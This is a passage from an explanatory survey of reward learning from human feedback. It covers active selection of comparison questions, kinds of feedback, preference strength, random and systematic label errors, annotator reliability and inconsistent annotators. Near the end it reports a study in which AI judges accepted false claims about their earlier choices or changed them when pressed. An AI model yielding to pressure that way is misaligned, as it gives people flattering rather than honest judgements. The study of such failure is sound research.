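Another approach starts from the learner's uncertainty about which reward function is right. For a question with two possible answers, uncertainty about the answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. The expected information gain is the present uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward function.

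Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If both predict a 50–50 split, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because either answer leaves them equally likely. If one predicts that annotators will choose A 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. An evening of watching the resident's thermostat switch, with predictions of 73% and 27%, gives 0.16 bits.

A simpler rule, entropy sampling, selects the questions whose answers the learner can predict least well. It ranks the 0-bit and 0.53-bit questions equally, because the learner gives A a 50% chance in both. An even split is the most informative case in the first table because it helps distinguish slightly different gaps. The 0-bit question also has an even split, but both reward functions give the same gap, so the answer can't distinguish them.

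Computing the exact gain for a neural network would require averaging over all plausible reward functions. Christiano and colleagues approximated this by training three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed annotators the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

### Tests against random questions

This rule did worse than choosing questions at random on some of the 2017 tasks, and Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model in place of annotators. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. The other rules, including entropy sampling, varied much more from run to run. D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches, which allow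 more frequent updates of the probabilities it relies on.

The best rule for choosing questions depends partly on the aim. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want the reward model to get the direction of every preference right. Suppose the learner's confidence interval for the reward gap runs from 0.5 to 2.5 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.4 for another. A rule for shrinking the widest interval would select the first pair, even though its direction is already clear. Zhao and Jun's methods concentrate on the second, because its interval includes zero and so leaves the direction uncertain. On real preference data, these methods needed fewer labels than existing methods.

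Labelling near-ties may be wasted effort, because ranking two nearly equal responses in the wrong order usually does little harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify the best response, since it could pick the best of three and still confuse the second with the third. That confusion matters if training uses all three scores, but a tiny difference between responses still matters less than a large one.

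Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most negative result for active selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, using fresh responses from the model in training and labels from automated judges. Active selection did not consistently beat random sampling on how often judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, and each cycle of selection, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the model's own responses were already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

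Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In training for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered the model's average score on standard benchmarks by nearly 10 points because performance collapsed in some runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed.

However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picks the prompts on which the model is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Those pairs have the most predictable labels by the p(1 − p) formula, so the result is weak evidence against D-optimal design or rules that favour near-ties.

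Whether the extra computation is worthwhile also depends on the price of a label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $25 of computing and $36 of labelling at the US minimum wage, so asking fewer questions would have saved little. If each label needs a specialist, spending twenty times as long selecting questions could be worthwhile, provided the selection rule reduces the number of labels needed.

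### Asking throughout training

In the 2017 experiments, when the questions were asked had a clearer effect than how they were selected. The Pong agent that repeated the same volley endlessly had a reward model trained only on labels from the start of training. To avoid such failures, Christiano and colleagues normally began with clips from an untrained agent and kept asking for labels as it improved. They asked less often over time, so that after twice as many steps they collected about half as many labels per step. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left labels for behaviour that appeared later.

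Human contractors could follow this schedule only roughly. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of labels from a program using the true reward. Often they did only as well as a set of program labels 40% smaller. The researchers suggest this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at uneven rates, which may have clustered their labels in narrow parts of the game.

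On the robotics tasks, which used 700 labels, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. Human labels worked better on one task, which involved a four-legged "ant". The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this turned out to be useful guidance. Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's labels did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier.

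The form of the question mattered too. In a test on the robotics tasks, the program compared single frames instead of clips. Performance differed greatly, and the researchers concluded that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and very short clips were inefficient because annotators needed time to work out what was happening. The researchers also tried fitting the reward model to exact numerical scores from the program instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the scale of rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

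### Treating all feedback as a choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparisons and demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common way to interpret them. The learner asks what options the person had and what behaviour each option stands for. It then assumes noisy rationality:

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

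Here c is the option the person chose, the sum runs over all options c′, and ψ(c) is the behaviour that c stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The behaviour itself |
| Pushing a robot arm | All possible pushes | The arm's original path, smoothly bent by the push |
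| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on |
| Positive or negative rating | The two ratings | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Any behaviour consistent with the words |

The row on ratings reflects evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations. A negative rating then means the robot did worse than expected, even if it behaved well in absolute terms.

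For example, suppose a person can switch off a robot that is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 2, and the learner doesn't know whether dirtying the rug reduces the reward by 5 or by nothing. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth −3 if the rug matters and 2 if it doesn't. With β = 1, the person presses the switch with probability σ(3) = 95% if the rug matters and σ(−2) = 12% if it doesn't. A press therefore shifts the odds by a factor of about 8 towards the rug mattering, and not pressing shifts them by a factor of about 19 towards it not mattering.

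That second inference is sound only if the person was watching. Someone in another room had no real choice, so the learner should infer nothing from the missing press. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the learner never observes them and can get them wrong, which leads to a worse estimate of the reward.

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each type. People also choose which type of feedback to give. For example, someone who switches a robot off instead of nudging it may think a nudge would not have been enough.

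### Which type of feedback is most informative

People can use the same formula for expected information gain to choose between types of feedback, and it can include how long each type takes to give. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds, with a simulated person who never erred. Demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. A mixture reduced errors more than demonstrations alone and faster than comparisons alone.

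*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, measured by the range of reward functions that each type of feedback leaves possible. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range, because a single demonstration implies that the person's route is at least as good as every alternative, whereas a comparison rules out only the reward functions that favour the other option. By 15 to 20 questions, comparisons were about as good as demonstrations. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

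Larian and colleagues proved that comparisons reveal more about the reward than other types of feedback when the amount of feedback is unlimited, but their proof needs strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and people must never make mistakes. People must also be able to compare any two courses of behaviour, even ones with different starting points, and at least one comparison must add information that the other type of feedback does not already imply. Under these assumptions the result almost follows from the definitions, since every demonstration, correction or stop is equivalent to one or more comparisons that people could have made directly. Comparisons can also rank poor options that a robot's demonstrator never takes, such as the direct route and the one through the flower bed.

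The proof treats a demonstration as a set of comparisons between individual outcomes, which doesn't work when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, a demonstrator who chooses the risky action shows that it is better on average, which can't be learned from error-free comparisons between a win, a loss and the safe outcome.

The advantage of comparisons can also disappear when the questions are poorly chosen. In a grid world with lava, where the teacher picked questions at random, emergency stops led to better policies than comparisons did. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while the two random routes in a comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it.

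Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the routes possible there do not vary all the features that matter elsewhere. In their experiments, a teacher who carefully chose both the environments and the questions produced almost perfect policies in environments held out for testing, while the same number of randomly chosen questions left clear errors. This teacher already knew the true reward, so the experiment indicates how much good questions could achieve. A learner choosing its own questions would probably do less well.

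Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared types of feedback by the policies they produced. They used ten simulated environments, mostly robots learning to walk or run, and trained reward models on six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations and actions
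- descriptive preferences, which say which of two such groups is better

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Across the environments, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions were also more robust to random errors that the researchers added to the feedback.

These results show that comparisons have no general advantage once the difficulty of giving feedback is set aside, but they don't mean that developers should replace comparisons with descriptions. Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback, all generated by a program, so the study did not measure the human effort involved. The demonstrations came from trained expert agents. Each description gave the average true reward for its group, and people would find it hard to supply 10,000 such numbers accurately.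 Comparisons may be attractive mainly because people find them easy.

Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. Agents trained on a weakly correlated reward came close to expert performance in one task, while agents trained on a highly correlated reward performed poorly in another. Narrowing the range of possible reward functions, which Larian and colleagues measured, may therefore not lead directly to better behaviour. Combining feedback types did not reliably help either. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single type in a running task, but did no better than the average type in a walking task.

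### Adding the strength of a preference

An ordinary comparison records which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum measured strength by asking annotators how much they would pay. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses signals that some projects already collect, such as how quickly annotators answer, whether they call a preference slight or clear, and how many of them agree.

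Such signals are hard to compare across people. A fast reader may answer quickly even when nearly undecided. ResponseRank therefore groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks them by strength only within each group. It then trains the reward model to predict larger gaps for the stronger preferences. For a group of two, with a predicted gap of s₁ for the stronger preference and s₂ for the weaker one, it maximises

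exp(s₁)/[exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂)/[exp(s₂) + 1]

If the model assigns a gap of 2 to the stronger preference and 0.5 to the weaker one, the ResponseRank likelihood is 0.46. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.14. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is 0.55 in both cases, because it depends only on how well the model predicts the two choices. When a group has only one comparison, ResponseRank reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so engineers can include labels that have no strength signal.

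In simulations where response times reflected strength of preference, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% of the data. On real comparisons of text, ranking by agreement among four annotators improved the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the ordinary model with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength of preference added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times did not help, possibly because annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

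The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, not labels, because measuring agreement relied on four people judging each pair. A project that normally asks one person per pair would have to pay for three more. It could instead use the same number of labels to cover four times as many pairs, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not test which would work better. Agreement also has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum identified in choice frequencies, since it measures how obvious a preference is, which may differ from how much the preference matters.

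## Wrong labels, random and systematic

The label counts in the previous section were based on the assumption that annotators reported their preferences correctly. A label is wrong when the annotator would have chosen the other response with enough time, care and knowledge. Unstable or divided preferences are a different problem, because there is no single right label. The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are, which comparisons they belong to, and whether the mistakes favour one kind of response.

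### What random flips do

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and a software fault then reverses 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The first product is the labels for A that the fault left alone, and the second is the labels for B that it turned into labels for A. The fitted reward gap falls from ln 4, or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. For any true rate p and flip rate ε,

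observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so enough labels will still show which response people prefer. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half they tend to favor the response people like less.

The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink unevenly. If annotators prefer C to D 99% of the time, the same fault reduces that gap from 4.60 to 1.35. No gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the preference. Stronger optimisation can't fully undo this. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response in a pair, raising η from 1 to 1.84 brings A's share back to 80%, but C's share reaches only 92% rather than 99%.

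Flips also make each label less informative. At a flip rate of ε, establishing which of two nearly equal responses is better takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Clear preferences are less affected. In the random-label experiments in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% unless every label was random, while accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell further.

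Error rates sometimes exceed one half. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels for a robot-hand task with the task's true reward and found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted it. Random labels would have contradicted it about half the time, so these annotators may have judged the movements by something the reward function left out.

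### Errors that favour one response

Now suppose that 60% of annotators prefer an accurate answer to a longer one, but 30% of them pick the longer one by mistake, perhaps because they don't check the facts. The other 40% prefer the longer answer and label it correctly. The accurate answer then gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the labels. The fitted gap changes from 0.41 in its favour to 0.32 against it, so the longer answer now scores higher.

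Only 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of these labels are wrong. If 18% of the labels had flipped at random, the accurate answer would still have led with 56% of them. Random flips eliminate a majority only when they reach 50% of the labels, but mistakes that all favour the longer answer overturn a 60% majority once they exceed 10% of the labels. An audit that found 82% of labels correct therefore couldn't show whether a model trained on them would learn the right order or the wrong one. A bias towards answers that agree with the user can reverse the order in the same way.

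Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones by shuffling the order of the answers. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the first answer 30% of the time when the second is better, but never wrongly choose the second. With shuffling, the better answer comes second half the time, so the bias acts like a 15% chance of flipping each label at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version for error rates that depend on which position holds the better answer. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias toward longer answers, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

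### Errors on particular comparisons

Annotators also make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested how this affects training on three simulated walking and running tasks. A program labelled pairs of clips using the true reward, and the researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of its labels. They chose which pairs to mislabel either at random or by particular features, such as whether the clips showed similar movements or the current reward model scored them almost equally. The agents learned with RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and correct random label errors.

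The table gives the average return over five runs when 40% of the labels were wrong. With 10% random errors, the returns were 848, 652 and 575.

| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 120 | 309 | 102 |
| Similar clips | 360 | 270 | 89 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 113 | 2 | 120 |
| A mix of similarity and uncertainty | 170 | 0.04 | 91 |

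On Walker, errors on similar clips did less harm than random errors, probably because similar clips usually have similar rewards. On HalfCheetah, the agent learned almost nothing when the errors fell on pairs for which the reward model had low confidence. The overall error rate was 40%, but every label below a certain confidence level was wrong. RIME was also poorly suited to finding these errors, because it looks for labels that contradict the reward model's predictions, and the reward model made no strong predictions for these pairs. The differences on Quadruped are small compared with the variation between runs.

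Targeted errors also tended to do more harm when only 10% of labels were wrong, leading to lower returns than random errors in 83% of the comparisons. Li and colleagues also compared RIME, which filters errors, with three algorithms that do not. RIME came first in 6% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so the filter seems to have hurt performance only on HalfCheetah.

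### Labels written by AI models

When AI models write the labels, their errors also cluster on particular comparisons. Li and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, to compare images from a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, yet the agent trained on its labels earned a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so the learned reward was still accurate for the large differences.

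The larger models had lower error rates, 7.0% and 0.8%, but their labels led to worse returns than random errors at the same rates (−158 against −22, and −46 against −23). These comparisons are weak because the researchers ran the larger models only once each. None of the models' labels were good enough to teach a robot arm to push a football into a goal. Their error rates on that task ranged from 30% to 46%, and the goal sometimes hid the ball.

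Mistakes that favour a style are a more serious problem for text. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a dataset in which 5% of the labels came from people and the rest from weaker reward models. The weaker models' disagreements with people clustered on particular styles, such as wordy or heavily formatted responses. With the human labels alone, the trained reward model predicted 66% of held-out human preferences. Adding AI labels that agreed with people 82% of the time raised this to 71%, but adding labels that agreed only 66% of the time lowered it to 64%.

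A small set of human labels can also correct an estimate based on AI labels. Suppose an AI picks the longer answer in 62% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 100 comparisons, labelled by both the AI and people, the AI picks the longer answer 64 times and people pick it 50 times. Subtracting this difference of 14 percentage points from 62% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer 48% of the time. If the AI and the people disagree on 30 of the 100 comparisons, the correction has a standard error of about 5 points. More AI labels would not reduce this error, because it comes from the small number of human labels.

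A partial correction can be better than a full one. If the AI's true bias is B and the variance of the correction is V, the best share of the correction to apply is B²/(B² + V). This share is about 88% for a bias of 14 points but only about 12% for a bias of 2 points, because the full correction would then add more random error than the bias it removed. Frankel and colleagues make a similar trade-off by estimating how much correction to apply at each training step. Their method reached 76% accuracy with AI labels that agreed with people 82% of the time, and 73% with labels that agreed 66% of the time. It reached 71% even when the labels came from an untrained network and agreed with people only half the time. That gain probably came from steadier training, since the labels contained no useful information.

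### Correcting for a known error rate

If engineers know that 20% of labels flipped at random, they can work back from the observed rate of 68%:

(0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8

To do the same in training, they replace the usual loss for each label with

[(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the flip rate ε is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss for the correct label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this correction for direct preference optimisation and puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

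The correction works only if the assumed error rate is right. If engineers assume 30% when the true rate is 20%, they infer that people prefer A 95% of the time, and the estimated gap rises from 1.39 to 2.94. The errors must also be random. In the example of the accurate and longer answers, an engineer who knew only that 18% of labels were wrong would calculate (0.42 − 0.18)/0.64 = 37.5%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 42%. The right calculation is 0.42/0.7 = 60%, which requires knowing that all the mistakes favoured the longer answer.

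Error rates also vary between comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found wrong labels from both people and AI models throughout public preference datasets, and notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

### Estimating error rates from a few clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, let the error rates differ between responses and between directions. They work with ratings of single responses as good or bad, such as a user's "like". For each response, μ is the chance that a good response gets a bad rating, and ν is the chance that a bad response gets a good one. Then

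observed rate of good ratings = ν + (1 − μ − ν) × true rate

Engineers can solve this for the true rate if μ + ν is less than 1 and they know both μ and ν, but they can't work out μ and ν from the ratings alone. If 68% of ratings are good, the true rate could be 80% with both error rates at 20%, or 68% with no errors.

The missing information comes from a small set of clean ratings, which developers might get from experts or by asking several people to rate the same response. A network estimates μ and ν for each noisy rating. The developers use these estimates to reconstruct the true ratings, and train the network until the reconstructed ratings resemble the clean ones for similar prompts and responses. They then train the reward model with a corrected loss like the one above, but with separate error rates for each response.

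Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training ratings clean and adding simulated errors to the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
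| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Separate error rates for each response | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The improvement over the best competing method is modest, and this is the fairest comparison because that method also used the clean ratings. The benefit carried over to trained behaviour. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, its score on the safety test HarmBench was 0.67 without correction, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with theirs.

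These results come from simulated errors, and Pan and colleagues leave extending the method to comparisons for future work. The method also depends on the clean ratings being correct. If the experts share the crowd's preference for long answers, the estimated error rates will not include that bias.

### Working out which annotators to trust

When several people label the same comparison, their past accuracy can matter more than the number of votes. Suppose two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that A is better are

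(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

A is therefore better with probability 80%, despite losing the vote.

Annotators' accuracy isn't known in advance, but software can estimate it from their disagreements. It guesses the right labels from the votes, estimates how often each annotator matches them, uses those estimates to revise the labels, and repeats. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, who could choose either response or call a tie. Their estimated accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 33% for random answers. Most of the few annotators below 40% had labelled too little for a stable estimate, so a low score is not good evidence that someone is careless.

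The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. The researchers dropped the ties and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagreed. With direct preference optimisation, this raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a set of difficult user requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B from 78.2% to 77.1%.

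Estimating annotators' accuracy from their disagreements fails when most of them make the same mistake. If the majority favour long answers because they do not check facts, the careful minority will disagree with them and look unreliable. The software will then give less weight to the careful annotators' labels.

Some annotators may be consistently wrong, for instance because they have misread the rating scale. Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by giving each annotator k a separate rationality parameter and allowing it to be negative:

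P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(βₖ [r(A) − r(B)])

βₖ is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who answers in reverse. The learner estimates these values together with the reward.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every βₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't determine which version is right. To choose between them, the method starts with equal trust in every annotator and a reward of zero for everything, so its first updates follow the majority. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed one, the method always learned the correct reward. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it always learned the opposite, and collecting more feedback from such a group doesn't help.

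The method can be very effective when most annotators are reliable. On a simulated running task with one reversed annotator out of four, it achieved a return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best competing method, which looked for individual wrong labels. In most of the tests with few labels, replacing a random annotator with a reversed one improved the results. In one test with 500 comparisons, the return rose from 263 to 533. The method works less well for people who reverse only some of their answers, because their βₖ moves towards zero and the learner largely ignores them. A single value per person also can't describe someone who judges short answers well but is misled by long ones. Hosseini and colleagues simulated all the annotators, so their experiments don't show how common reversed annotators are.

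### Cleaning large datasets

Public datasets contain tens of millions of comparisons, far more than people could check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million and selected 26 million for training. Annotators first verified a small set. Language models then labelled more comparisons, using prompts that included similar human-checked examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results and, in each of eight rounds, looked for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. For the remaining data, software kept most labels that matched the reward model's predictions and sent the others to language models to recheck.

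Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on a reward model trained with the small starting set. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved alone.

The annotators' resources mattered even more. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, from a starting score of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had written guidance for each comparison, and 3.2 points when they had guidance, search engines and AI assistants, and were required to check facts and run code. The three groups of comparisons initially differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the gain of 0.4 points but not the gain of 3.2.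 Many mistakes probably came from things that annotators could not tell by reading the responses, so asking more people to read the same text would not have corrected them.

When Liu and colleagues added discarded comparisons with their labels flipped, the average score of their best 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. By the formula for random flips, reversing labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, so the selection process had removed many wrong labels. A model trained on just 290,000 comparisons from an early version of the dataset also beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

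Selecting labels that agree with a reward model could reinforce its biases, since a correct label that contradicts one of the model's mistakes looks like an error. The human-checked examples are meant to prevent this, and one result suggests that they did for biases about style. One benchmark tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. On its hardest part, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million selected comparisons was 86.5% accurate, compared with 54.0% for an earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

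## Answers that do not express one clear preference

Correcting a label makes sense only if there is a right one, and sometimes there isn't. An annotator may have no view about two responses and pick one because the task requires an answer. Another may form a view on the spot, and would have formed a different one if the question had been worded differently. Two annotators may interpret the word "helpful" differently, or they may agree on its meaning but want different things. The data look alike in all four cases, but the developer's best response differs. A reward model can learn nothing from an answer with no view behind it, whereas the developer needs to know when annotators' values differ.

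Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagreed in two public datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted every likely cause of disagreement. Response length was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. For example, when a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, both fair readings of the request. Errors in the responses, such as made-up facts, were a likely cause in only 14% and 24%.

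### Annotators with no stable view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens when people rate AI systems, and that developers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

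Ghafouri and colleagues looked at two datasets. PRISM contains scores that about 1,500 people from 75 countries gave to model responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful the same 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The example of 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of 100 was one about trafficking children. In each dataset, they used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

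Neither percentage is a firm estimate. In an appendix that draws PRISM pairs from a much larger pool with the same similarity threshold, 55% are inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of them differ in meaning according to the researchers' analysis, so a gap between the scores for those four may be correct. On the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

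Stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored exactly the same response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the annotator having no view, mostly because they could think of no reason to feel strongly about content such as a greeting. They classed 14 as views built on the spot. In one of these, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, including a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications are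 interpretations, since nobody can directly observe whether a person had a view. And because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, we can't use the 25 out of 44 to estimate how often annotators have no view.

People may not notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 annotators to choose between two responses and then explain the choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, this page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead. The annotators missed the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This fits the idea that people form preferences as they answer, but doesn't prove it. The page did not show the two responses side by side, so an annotator could have had a real preference and forgotten the text. Some explanations also matched the original choice.

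Wu's tests of 15 AI judges suggest that replacing people with AI judges would not solve the problem. Nine of the models almost always objected when falsely told they had chosen the other response. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, and 52% of the time when its first answer had been only a choice. When Wu reported the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time.

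### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked how much inconsistent annotators affect the harm verdicts in PluriHarms, using a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the person's ratings)

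A value well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, while a value of 1 means that those ratings vary as much as their ratings of randomly selected prompts. The half of the annotators with lower values gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average than those of the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and classed a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

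Their appendix supports a smaller figure than 18.6%. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of only consistent annotators change the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and panels of only inconsistent annotators change it on 11 prompts. Only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%.

It is also unclear whether the new verdicts are better. The measure compares a person's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, and those prompts can range from innocent to dangerous. Someone who rates three privacy prompts 10, 50 and 90 because the prompts differ in danger can look less consistent than someone who rates all three 80. Removing the first person would raise the average harm rating without removing any mistakes. The result does show that the choice of annotators can change the verdict on a fair number of borderline prompts, at least with panels this small.

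Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections. One is that existing noise models, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could absorb the inconsistency. They reply that different cases need different treatment: developers should drop answers with no view behind them, but ask a better question when answers depend on wording. They also say that a standard noise model would handle the tilt towards leniency badly, though the evidence for that tilt depends on the measure just described. Another objection is that errors average out over many labels. Random errors do, but a response to wording that most annotators share does not. A third is that the annotators were just not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and varies with the type of content.

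On cost, they argue that even a small set of repeated questions would be useful. They accept that human ratings may matter less as developers turn to automatic checks, but expect the ratings to remain central to safety training and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. Most importantly, they have not shown that filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

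### Different readings of the same question

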